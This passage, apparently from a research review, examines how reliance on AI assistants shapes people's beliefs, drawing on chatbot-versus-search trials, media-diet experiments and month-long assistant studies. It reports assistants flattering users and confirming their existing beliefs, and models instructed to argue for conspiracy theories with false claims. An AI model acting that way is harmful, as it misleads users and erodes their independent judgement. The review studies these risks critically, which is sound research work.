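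#### What the study found

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe ratings, at about one conversation in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential. The rate may differ for other assistants, because they behave differently and attract different users.

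Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each of those on health and on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to dependence among people who mostly ask for personal advice.

In the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion potential, the assistant agreed with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely, more often than it invented something outright, which was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it, which resembles the belief spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

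The study also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret something never return to tell the assistant. That is likely, but false alarms could make the rates too high. The study found no such signs for value judgements, where they are also hardest to detect from a single conversation.

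#### Signs of higher risk

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely without amounting to it:

- authority projection, or treating the assistant as a superior whose guidance settles matters
- attachment, such as regarding it as a romantic partner or close friend
- reliance and dependency, which means needing it to get through daily life
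- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation

Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor, and so did the share of these conversations with signs of actual harm. Part of this pattern may come from overlap in the definitions. A user repeatedly asking "what should I do" can count toward both action distortion and dependence, and the same model rated both from the same text.

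The reliance rating identifies extreme cases. At the severe level, users asked whether to shower or eat first and were distressed about reaching their message limit. In roughly a quarter of the conversations rated moderate or severe for reliance, the user's other sources of support were missing, estranged or rejected. These users have few independent sources to consult, even if they want to check an answer.

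#### The trend and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

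The rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about plain failures such as broken code, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated conversations. The trend could therefore appear even if ordinary use had not changed.

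Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. They also gave higher ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got lower ratings than average, but the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret, so low ratings are expected. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

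Because training rewards answers that people rate highly, the researchers also tested one of Anthropic's "preference models", which predict what people will like. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

#### A company's model judging the company's assistant

Outside researchers can't check the ratings against the original conversations because the conversations are private. Anthropic's interest in the results is also a concern, although the findings are unflattering and the researchers published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study.

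The study used one Claude model to judge the accuracy of answers from other Claude models. About 60% of those answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the judge would mark it as accurate. The judge is not an independent source in Goldman's sense. The study should therefore be better at finding flattery and delusion, which are visible in the conversation, than ordinary errors that the models share.

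Sharma and colleagues would probably have judged the nurse's conversation harmless. She asked a short factual question and got a clear answer, with no distress, flattery or request for a verdict. Any harm came three months later, in a committee room. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't track a user across chats or see what she later did at work.

### Counting sources

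Dependence on one assistant also means not using other sources, and media researchers have a way to measure how concentrated a person's sources are. They start with the share of her exposure that comes from each one. Write these shares as *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, adding up to 1. The entropy *H* measures how evenly they are spread, and the effective number of sources is its exponential:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad N_{\text{effective}} = e^{H}$$

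If someone gets 80% of her information from an assistant, 10% from a newspaper and 10% from a friend, *H* is about 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9, so her sources are about as concentrated as if she used two equally. The effective number would be 3 if the three shares were equal and 1 if she had a single source. A plain count would be 3 for anyone who uses all three sources, however rarely she reads the newspaper.

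The result depends on what the researcher counts. An assistant's share of a person's time can differ from its share of the questions she asks or the claims she reads, because it may answer in ten seconds what would take ten minutes to find in a newspaper. The result also depends on the range of topics measured. A person who gets all her medical information from an assistant and all her political news from one television channel, in equal amounts, has an effective number of 2 overall but 1 on each topic, so she has nothing to compare either source with.

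The formula also treats differently named sources as separate. If the friend and the newspaper's reporter both got their information from the same assistant, the nurse would still score 1.9, although everything she heard had one origin. An assistant that searches the web may draw on ten pages for one answer, and a researcher has to decide whether to count one source or ten. Ten seems too many when the user reads only the summary and the assistant chose what to include.

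Browsing records like those Pew and Yazan et al. collected could supply some of the shares, but they would miss conversations with friends and anything read on paper. The shares also measure only exposure, so a low effective number means that someone has had little opportunity to compare sources, but doesn't measure how much she believes of what she reads.

### Would she have believed it anyway?

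None of these measures shows whether a particular belief would be different if the assistant had answered differently. Guingrich and colleagues count a belief as uptake only if it would be, and this is close to what people mean when they worry that an assistant is deciding what they think. If the page about Kant had mentioned that scholars disagree, the nurse might have argued more cautiously in committee. But she might also have skipped that sentence, or picked up the simpler version from a colleague a week later.

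Each person reads only one version of the page, so researchers can't observe what she would have thought after reading the other. Randomised experiments like the one by Shu and colleagues can estimate the average shift in opinion by comparing groups, but researchers can't tell from that average whose opinion changed.

An experiment could estimate a range for the share of people whose beliefs depend on the answer they got. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group a page saying that Kant ruled out every lie, and give the other half a page describing the dispute. Six months later, 60% of the first half and 35% of the second believe that he ruled out every lie. Then between 25% and 60% of people would believe it after reading the first page but not after reading the second. The lower figure is the difference between the two groups, and the upper one assumes that nobody who believed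 it after the first page would have believed it after the second. These results alone could not show whether the nurse's belief depended on the answer.

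## Are people who ask an assistant better informed than people who search?

Without an assistant, the nurse would probably have used a search engine, and she might have found an unqualified claim that Kant forbade every lie on the first page she opened. Asking an assistant left her worse informed only if searching would have informed her better. Results from experiments comparing the two vary, depending largely on what people have to do with the information afterwards.

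### A British trial of chatbots against search

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared using chatbots with searching the internet in a randomised trial of 1,147 people in the UK, reported in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one member works at Anthropic, which makes one of the chatbots. The team also estimates, from a separate survey after the 2024 general election, that as many as 13% of eligible voters had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

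Each participant in the trial researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Of the 1,147 people, 584 used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated 16 statements, half of them true, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statements covered all four topics, so the two topics a person hadn't researched served as a comparison.

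Both groups became slightly better informed, with almost no difference between them in the main analysis, which also included the unresearched topics. In that analysis, researching a topic widened the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones by 0.26, in the units of the statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The changes on researched topics alone were a little larger for chatbot users. Their agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points, compared with 0.08 among searchers, and their agreement with false statements fell by 0.18, compared with 0.10.

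Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, which is a stronger claim than this interval supports. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible, and they point out that their interval encloses that zone. To show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the zone instead. The trial detected no difference, but it does not rule out one as large as half the average benefit of doing the research.

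The two groups' trust in institutions, experts, media and technology also changed by similar amounts. Both groups' political opinions moved slightly in a progressive direction. The researchers found no difference in extremism either, but their measure of it was poor. They counted people whose opinion crossed 3.5, which they call the centre of the scale, although the centre of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Someone who moved from mild to total agreement would have become more extreme without crossing either point.

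In separate trials with another 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic. These versions changed people's beliefs no more than the ordinary one. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where brief sycophantic conversations made attitudes more extreme. A sycophantic model may have fewer opportunities to flatter people who are looking up facts than people who are discussing their opinions, but neither team tested this.

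Chatbot users spent an average of 18 minutes on their two topics, and searchers spent 20. Few people put that much effort into a passing question about immigration policy, so the trial compares two groups who researched fairly diligently and can't show what happens when someone reads one answer and stops. The trial's chatbots also mostly answered from their training, whereas many assistants now search the web, and search engines now put AI summaries above their links.

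### How deep the knowledge goes

In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Melumad and Yun asked people to use what they had learned. Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes the usual design. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary Google results. They could take as much time and ask as many questions as they wanted. Then they wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

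People who had used a language model wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. They also felt they had learned less and put less effort into the writing. Readers who didn't know which tool each writer had used found the language-model group's advice less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it.

One possible explanation is that Google had simply shown people more varied material. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment that addressed this. The 1,979 participants could each type only one query, and all of them got the same prepared facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment kept everyone on Google and compared the ordinary links with Google's AI Overview. In both experiments, the summaries led to shallower knowledge. The result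 was the same when the model added web links to its summaries, because people who had read a summary had little interest in the sources behind it.

Participants' feeling that they learned more from links is weak evidence that they did, because Fisher and colleagues found that searching makes people overrate their ability to explain things. The advice they wrote is stronger evidence, since strangers judged it without knowing where it came from. But a knowledgeable writer who makes little effort can also produce thin advice. Participants got the same pay whatever they wrote, and the language-model users felt less invested in the task. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) also says that the language-model users "retained less", but the abstract of *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus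 Web Search* doesn't mention a memory test.

In an older study with similar results, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) report that language models reduced students' mental effort but made their scientific inquiry shallower.

### Recognising a truth and being able to explain it

The British result and the depth-of-learning results can both be right, because they concern different abilities. In the British trial, people saw a statement and said how far they agreed with it, so they only had to recognise it as the sort of thing they had read. Someone writing advice has to remember the points unprompted, choose among them and connect them.

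Suppose the nurse had read on a better page that scholars disagree about whether Kant forbade all lies. A week later, she could probably mark that sentence as true on a questionnaire. Telling the committee *why* scholars disagree is much harder, and she would need to do that to defend the point or notice when it didn't apply.

Time spent on research could also explain the results, apart from the difference in abilities. The British chatbot users spent nearly as long on their research as the searchers did, whereas Melumad and Yun's language-model users spent less time learning than the people who used links. If so, an assistant would do no harm to someone who kept asking it questions for as long as she would have searched. Giving the same people both a true-or-false test and a writing task would help separate these explanations, but nobody in the British trial had to write anything.

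Recognition is enough for many everyday questions. Someone checking whether a polling station is open at nine in the evening doesn't need to understand electoral law in depth, and Melumad herself recommends AI for quick factual answers.

### Telling true from false in three countries

A third kind of test measures whether people can judge claims for themselves. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) studied genuine photographs with false captions, such as a picture from a 2020 rally in Amish Ohio shared as evidence about Pennsylvania voters in 2024. They report a sample of about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, but the group sizes they list add up to 4,282.

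One group saw links to the original sources, another read a written fact-check, a third talked to a fact-checking chatbot built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, and a control group saw unrelated news. The chatbot led people through five steps, asking whether the caption fitted the picture and where the claim came from, and gave its verdict at the end. Participants then rated how true and how fake each claim seemed, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for discernment, which measured how well people told true claims from false ones.

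| Group | Gain in discernment over control (*d*) | Change in willingness to share false claims (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Written fact-check | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Chatbot | 0.10 | −0.12 |

Only the chatbot's gain in discernment was statistically significant, and it was tiny. The researchers compared each group with the control group, so the result doesn't establish that the chatbot improved discernment more than the written fact-check did. All three methods made people less willing to share false claims, and the links did this as well as the chatbot.

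When people judged claims without help a week later, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Relative to the control group, chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.10 points on the five-point scale (*p* = 0.09), while the other two groups had barely changed. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline specific to the chatbot, although the pooled evidence is borderline and the results varied between countries and between ways of running the test. The safer conclusion is that walking people through a check once didn't teach them to do it themselves.

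The experiment is also a poor guide to searching, because the links group was given the relevant sources instead of having to find them. Jaidka and colleagues cite another experiment, with 894 people in the United States and India, that comes closer to everyday use. People who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than people who got the same information as a plain list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

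### When the assistant argues for something false

The chatbots in the British trial presumably improved people's beliefs because most of what they said was true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on whether people would notice if a chatbot's claims weren't mostly true. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had secretly told to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

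The table gives the average change in belief, in points. The last column is the share of the model's checkable claims that were false when it was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Told to argue for | Told to argue against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
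| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average about as good at spreading a false belief as at weakening one. But with the safeguards removed, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

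Participants couldn't tell from the conversation which kind of model they had. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and rated the two models as about equally unbiased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after a misleading conversation than after an honest one. Relying on an assistant because past conversations went well is therefore a poor way to avoid being misled, since a misleading conversation can seem to go better than an honest one.

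When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds, and its power to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had about 64% of the standard model's effect. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context, as an accurate but slanted summary can, so checking each sentence would not protect a reader.

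The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which behaved as if it had the accuracy instruction built in. The researchers had told all four models in that experiment that they could invent evidence. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theory, it still argued against it in most conversations, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies' models mostly complied.

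Corrections also worked. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, dealt with the exact claims the person had just heard, and began with an admission of deceit. A person who picks up a mistake from an ordinary answer gets no such notice, and by the time she sees a correction, she may no longer connect the mistake with the assistant.

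These experiments show what models can do when instructed to mislead, not whether assistants promote conspiracy theories when someone simply asks about one. They also deliberately used undecided participants, so the effects on firm believers or sceptics could be smaller.

### How often are the answers wrong?

The fact-checks in the conspiracy experiments give a rough idea of how accurate a model is when it isn't set up to deceive. When the standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its checkable claims were false. With the accuracy instruction, 4.0% were false when it argued against a theory and 5.9% when it argued for one.

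A low rate per claim can still mean a fair number of conversations with a mistake in them. The standard model made about 12.6 checkable claims per conversation. If 4.5% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, the chance that a conversation contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{12.6} \approx 0.44$$

Real errors probably cluster, because a model will make several mistakes about a subject it handles badly and none about the next one. The share of conversations with an error would then be lower than 44%, but those conversations would contain more errors on average.

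These percentages are a weak basis for estimating everyday error rates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more accurate. GPT-4o was also arguing about well-known conspiracy theories, which fact-checkers have covered extensively, and it may do worse on very recent news or an obscure point of law. The checking wasn't fully independent either, because Costello and colleagues used another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar, which looks claims up on the web. They cite earlier evidence that Sonar agrees well with human fact-checkers, but both systems could miss an error that is common on the web, as the one about Kant may be.

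## What does reliance on one source do over weeks and months?

Most experiments on AI assistants end within an hour, but the nurse may use hers for years. Researchers who study television and newspapers have followed people for much longer, so their work is a useful guide to what happens when someone gets most of their information about a subject from one source. The guide is imperfect because a television channel can't answer questions, but long-term studies of assistants will face the same two problems. Heavy users of a source differ from light users in other ways, and an effect that is clear after a month may be gone two months later.

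### Television and fear of crime

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began a long study of American television in the late 1960s. He and his colleagues counted violent acts in its programmes and found far more than in real life. According to his cultivation theory, heavy viewers gradually come to think the real world is like the one on television. They see much the same picture in one programme after another for years, so no single programme has to persuade them. A belief acquired this way would be a background belief, since few viewers could say which programme led them to think that cities are dangerous.

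Researchers usually test the theory with surveys that ask people how much television they watch, then ask a question to which television and official statistics suggest different answers, such as how likely someone is to be involved in violence in a given week. Heavy viewers give the television answer more often, but the difference is small. Meta-analyses of these surveys put the average correlation at about 0.1. If half of all people were heavy viewers and half of all answers were television answers, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of heavy viewers gave the television answer, compared with 45% of light viewers.

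Gerbner's group argued that comparing heavy and light viewers understates television's influence, because even light viewers watched a good deal of it and lived among people who watched more. That may be right, but surveys can't confirm it when almost everyone watches some television. Researchers will have the same difficulty with AI assistants if nearly everyone uses them.

A correlation of this size could also appear if television had no influence. Imagine 100 people in a dangerous neighbourhood, 65 of whom watch a lot of television because they prefer to stay in, and 100 people in a safe neighbourhood, 35 of whom watch a lot. Regardless of how much they watch, 60% of people in the dangerous neighbourhood and 20% in the safe one are afraid of crime. Then 46 of the 100 heavy viewers are afraid, compared with 34 of the 100 light viewers. The correlation between viewing and fear is about 0.12,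 even though television has no effect on fear in this example.

Interviewing the same people several times removes part of this problem. *From partisan media to misperception* uses three rounds of interviews from the 2012 US presidential election to compare each person with herself at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as where they live, can't affect the result. Use of conservative media was associated with a widening gap in people's feelings about the two main candidates, and the wider gap was associated with false beliefs critical of the Democrat. But the method can't rule out causes that change over time. For example, someone may turn to conservative media because she is growing angrier with a candidate.

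### A month of CNN for Fox viewers

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning what people watch. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, American political scientists, did this in 2020 by paying regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television network, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. They told Picot in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) gives the cut-offs as at least 500 minutes of Fox and less than 30 minutes of CNN a month.

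Everyone in the experiment first agreed to watch some CNN if the researchers paid them. Broockman and Kalla then randomly chose which households to pay. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people were in the paid group and 459 in the unpaid group. The paid viewers earned $15 an hour for four weeks if they passed surprise quizzes about the programmes. On average they got 12.4 of the 15 quiz questions right, so most of them evidently watched. The comparison between the groups is fair because both contained only people willing to watch CNN for money, but the results may not apply to Fox viewers who would have refused.

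*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the participants as mostly strong conservatives who normally watched 14 hours of Fox a week. During the experiment, the paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers surveyed both groups three days after the payments stopped.

The paid viewers had changed their minds about several matters of fact. They were less likely than the unpaid group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. They were also less likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies.

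Their political loyalties changed much less. Their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 to 100, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their attitudes to policing and climate change stayed about the same. A person's background beliefs, the facts she reasons from, can therefore change while she keeps her opinions and her party.

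Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports the facts that suit its own side and leaves out others. CNN covered the Trump administration's failures over COVID-19 much more than Fox did, but gave less attention to Trump's success in getting Israel and several Arab states to normalise relations. The paid viewers had therefore added a source that also left out facts, though different ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of watching CNN from the effect of watching less Fox, since the payments changed both.

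The paid viewers learned from CNN without coming to like it any better. People can evidently pick up beliefs from a source they distrust, so a user who says she doesn't really trust her assistant may still be absorbing what it tells her. The month did change what the viewers thought of Fox, their usual source. After seeing what it left out, they disagreed more, by 0.20 standard deviations, with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad.

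### Why the changes faded

Two months after the experiment, the effects had "largely receded as treated participants primarily returned to their prior viewing habits", according to the researchers quoted in News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). Drop-out is unlikely to explain this, because Truth or Fiction reports that 727 of the 763 participants answered the later survey.

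The quotation suggests that the effects faded because people went back to Fox. That is plausible, and it fits a simple account of accumulation in which a source's influence lasts only as long as people keep using it. But the researchers did not randomly assign viewers to go back, and the effects may have faded for other reasons. By late November the election was over, so questions about campaign rallies were no longer about current events. People may also have forgotten some of what they saw. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to keep paying a randomly chosen part of the group to watch CNN.

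If returning to Fox was the main cause, then a single source keeps its influence partly by repeating itself, and that influence may weaken when someone switches to another source. This would be fairly good news about political beliefs, since the news covers politics every day. The Fox viewers returned to a network that contradicted what they had learned from CNN, but the nurse's belief about Kant and lying could last because the subject is unlikely to come up in her ordinary week.

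The study was still awaiting peer review when most of these articles appeared. The *Journal of Politics* published it in 2025, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The study tested only switching viewers from Fox to CNN. Broockman and Kalla chose that direction because they had a limited budget and wanted to study how viewers judged the sitting president, a Republican.

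### Uncensored news in Beijing

CNN had been available to these viewers all along, and they went back to ignoring it when the payments stopped. Poynter (2022) quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media have real power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". People may also misjudge the alternatives. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) reports, from surveys linked to browsing records, that people are hostile to news outlets on the other political side that they rarely visit. It argues that this hostility rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes, which exposure can correct. But a month of watching CNN did not change the Fox viewers' opinion of it.

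Broockman and Kalla based their design on an experiment that the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, and Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Some of the students also got temporary encouragement to use it, including payment for reading the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The researchers then followed the students for about 18 months.

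Access alone made almost no difference, because students given only access did not read politically sensitive news. The encouraged students did read it, and they continued after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge of current events, beliefs about the economy and political attitudes all changed, and the changes lasted.

Both the students and the Fox viewers were paid to start a new habit, but only the students kept it up. The students may have discovered something they hadn't known they would value, whereas the Fox viewers already had a firm opinion of CNN and were giving up evening programmes they liked. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups also differed in age, country and much else.

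The Beijing result makes it doubtful that people will compare sources simply because they can. The students who were given only access seem to have lacked a reason to look. An assistant's user is in a better position than those students were, because in most countries no government stops her from opening a second source, and the assistant may even supply the link. Yet when Yazan and colleagues put a search button next to a chatbot's answers, almost a third of participants never opened an ordinary website.

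### Four weeks with a fact-checking assistant

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people who regularly check the news with an assistant get worse at judging it alone. They followed 67 people in the US and UK, who judged whether news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake. The pictures in the fake items came from an image generator. The assistant was built on GPT-4o, had access to Google's search results, and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer.

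The study covered four weeks, but participants used the assistant in only three sessions, at the start, after two weeks and after four. Each session had the same steps:

1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with the assistant, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items without the assistant.

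| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With the assistant, compared with the same items just before (average of three sessions) | +21.3 |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |
| Alone just after using the assistant, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The improvement with the assistant is the least surprising result, because the assistant could answer nearly every item correctly. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. Rani and colleagues had tested the assistant on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if it had made mistakes.

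The fall of 15.3 points has had the most attention. It compares judgements made just after using the assistant in week 4 with judgements made just after using it in week 0. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons), an article from MIT, where the researchers work, wrongly describes it as a comparison with "before the study started". With four items to judge, the average person got about 0.6 fewer right.

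Judgements at the start of a session are a better test of lasting skill, since participants had not used the study's assistant for two weeks. These fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the study doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability or rule out a substantial one. It is clearer that three sessions of being told the right answer did not noticeably improve participants' judgement. Similarly, Jaidka and colleagues found that the small benefit of their fact-checking chatbot had disappeared a week later.

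### What else could explain the fall?

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same task without AI. This is a serious gap, because people might have done worse by week 4 anyway. The sessions lasted 40 minutes and the new items always came last, so someone who found the task interesting the first time may have hurried through the end of it the third time. The researchers mention both fatigue and short-term dependence on the assistant as possible causes of the decline.

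The items may also have differed in difficulty between sessions. Almost all of the fall in accuracy came from the fake items, where it dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on the real items hardly changed. This could be because people stopped looking closely at suspicious pictures and relied on the assistant, or because the fakes in the last session happened to be more convincing. Rani and colleagues chose items at random, which reduces this risk, but they had only 49 in all, and their statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between items.

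Of 105 recruits, 28 left before the end and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so more than a third are missing from the results. The analysis compares the same 67 people at each point, so the fall can't come from good judges leaving and poor ones staying. But people who complete every session may respond to an assistant differently from people who give up. The size of the data set is also unclear. Under the paper's design, 67 people would have made about 2,700 judgements, but the paper reports 4,536.

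The conversations give mixed evidence on whether people became more passive. Rani and colleagues searched them for phrases that suggested agreement with the assistant, such as "you're right", or questioning, such as "are you sure". Signs of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the four weeks. But signs of questioning were also slightly more common at the end than at the beginning (15.6%, against 12.8%), and signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%.

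The researchers also sorted participants by how their written comments changed. They counted 14 of the 67 as "dependency developers", who moved from relying on themselves to accepting what the assistant told them, and 8 as "growing skeptics", who became more critical of it. These categories are less distinct than they sound, since the paper quotes one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both.

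### 28 days of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest month-long trial of a commercial assistant so far described in any detail. The trial measured people's feelings more than their beliefs. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the results for 981 of them. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

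The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The last two differ from epistemic dependence. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use meant using it compulsively, with harm to other parts of life.

The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who used voice were a little less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent with the chatbot. The abstract of a revised version reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, so accounts of the trial that cite the earlier results for voice and topic are out of date.

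The March version also reported that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers took their starting scores into account. This finding has the same weakness as the surveys of television viewers. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

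Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the overall effect of using ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with others, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could account for both.

Exposure was also low. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. The fact-checking study involved at most two hours per person. The Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment were paid to watch CNN and watched more than 20 hours of it in a similar period, so that experiment is better evidence of what a month of heavy use can do.

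### Whom people want to ask next

A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), used the same trial to study something closer to dependence on one source. Participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

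The result depended on what people had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, became no more eager to discuss their personal lives with AI. This suggests that using an assistant for one purpose doesn't automatically make people want it for another. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, comparing the topic groups gives better evidence of cause than the overall change, which could reflect anything that happened that month.

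Random assignment should have made the three groups similar, but 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in groups of roughly 330, but uneven drop-out might. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) remained in the analysis. If people who disliked telling a chatbot about their private lives tended to leave the personal group, those who remained would have been more open to AI from the start, and perhaps also more likely to warm to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but that can't fully correct for who left.

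These are also stated preferences, and nobody recorded whether participants confided in friends less often. Some groups in the personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues also became less comfortable asking friends for advice, but this was also self-reported.

### Trying a source makes people more willing to use it

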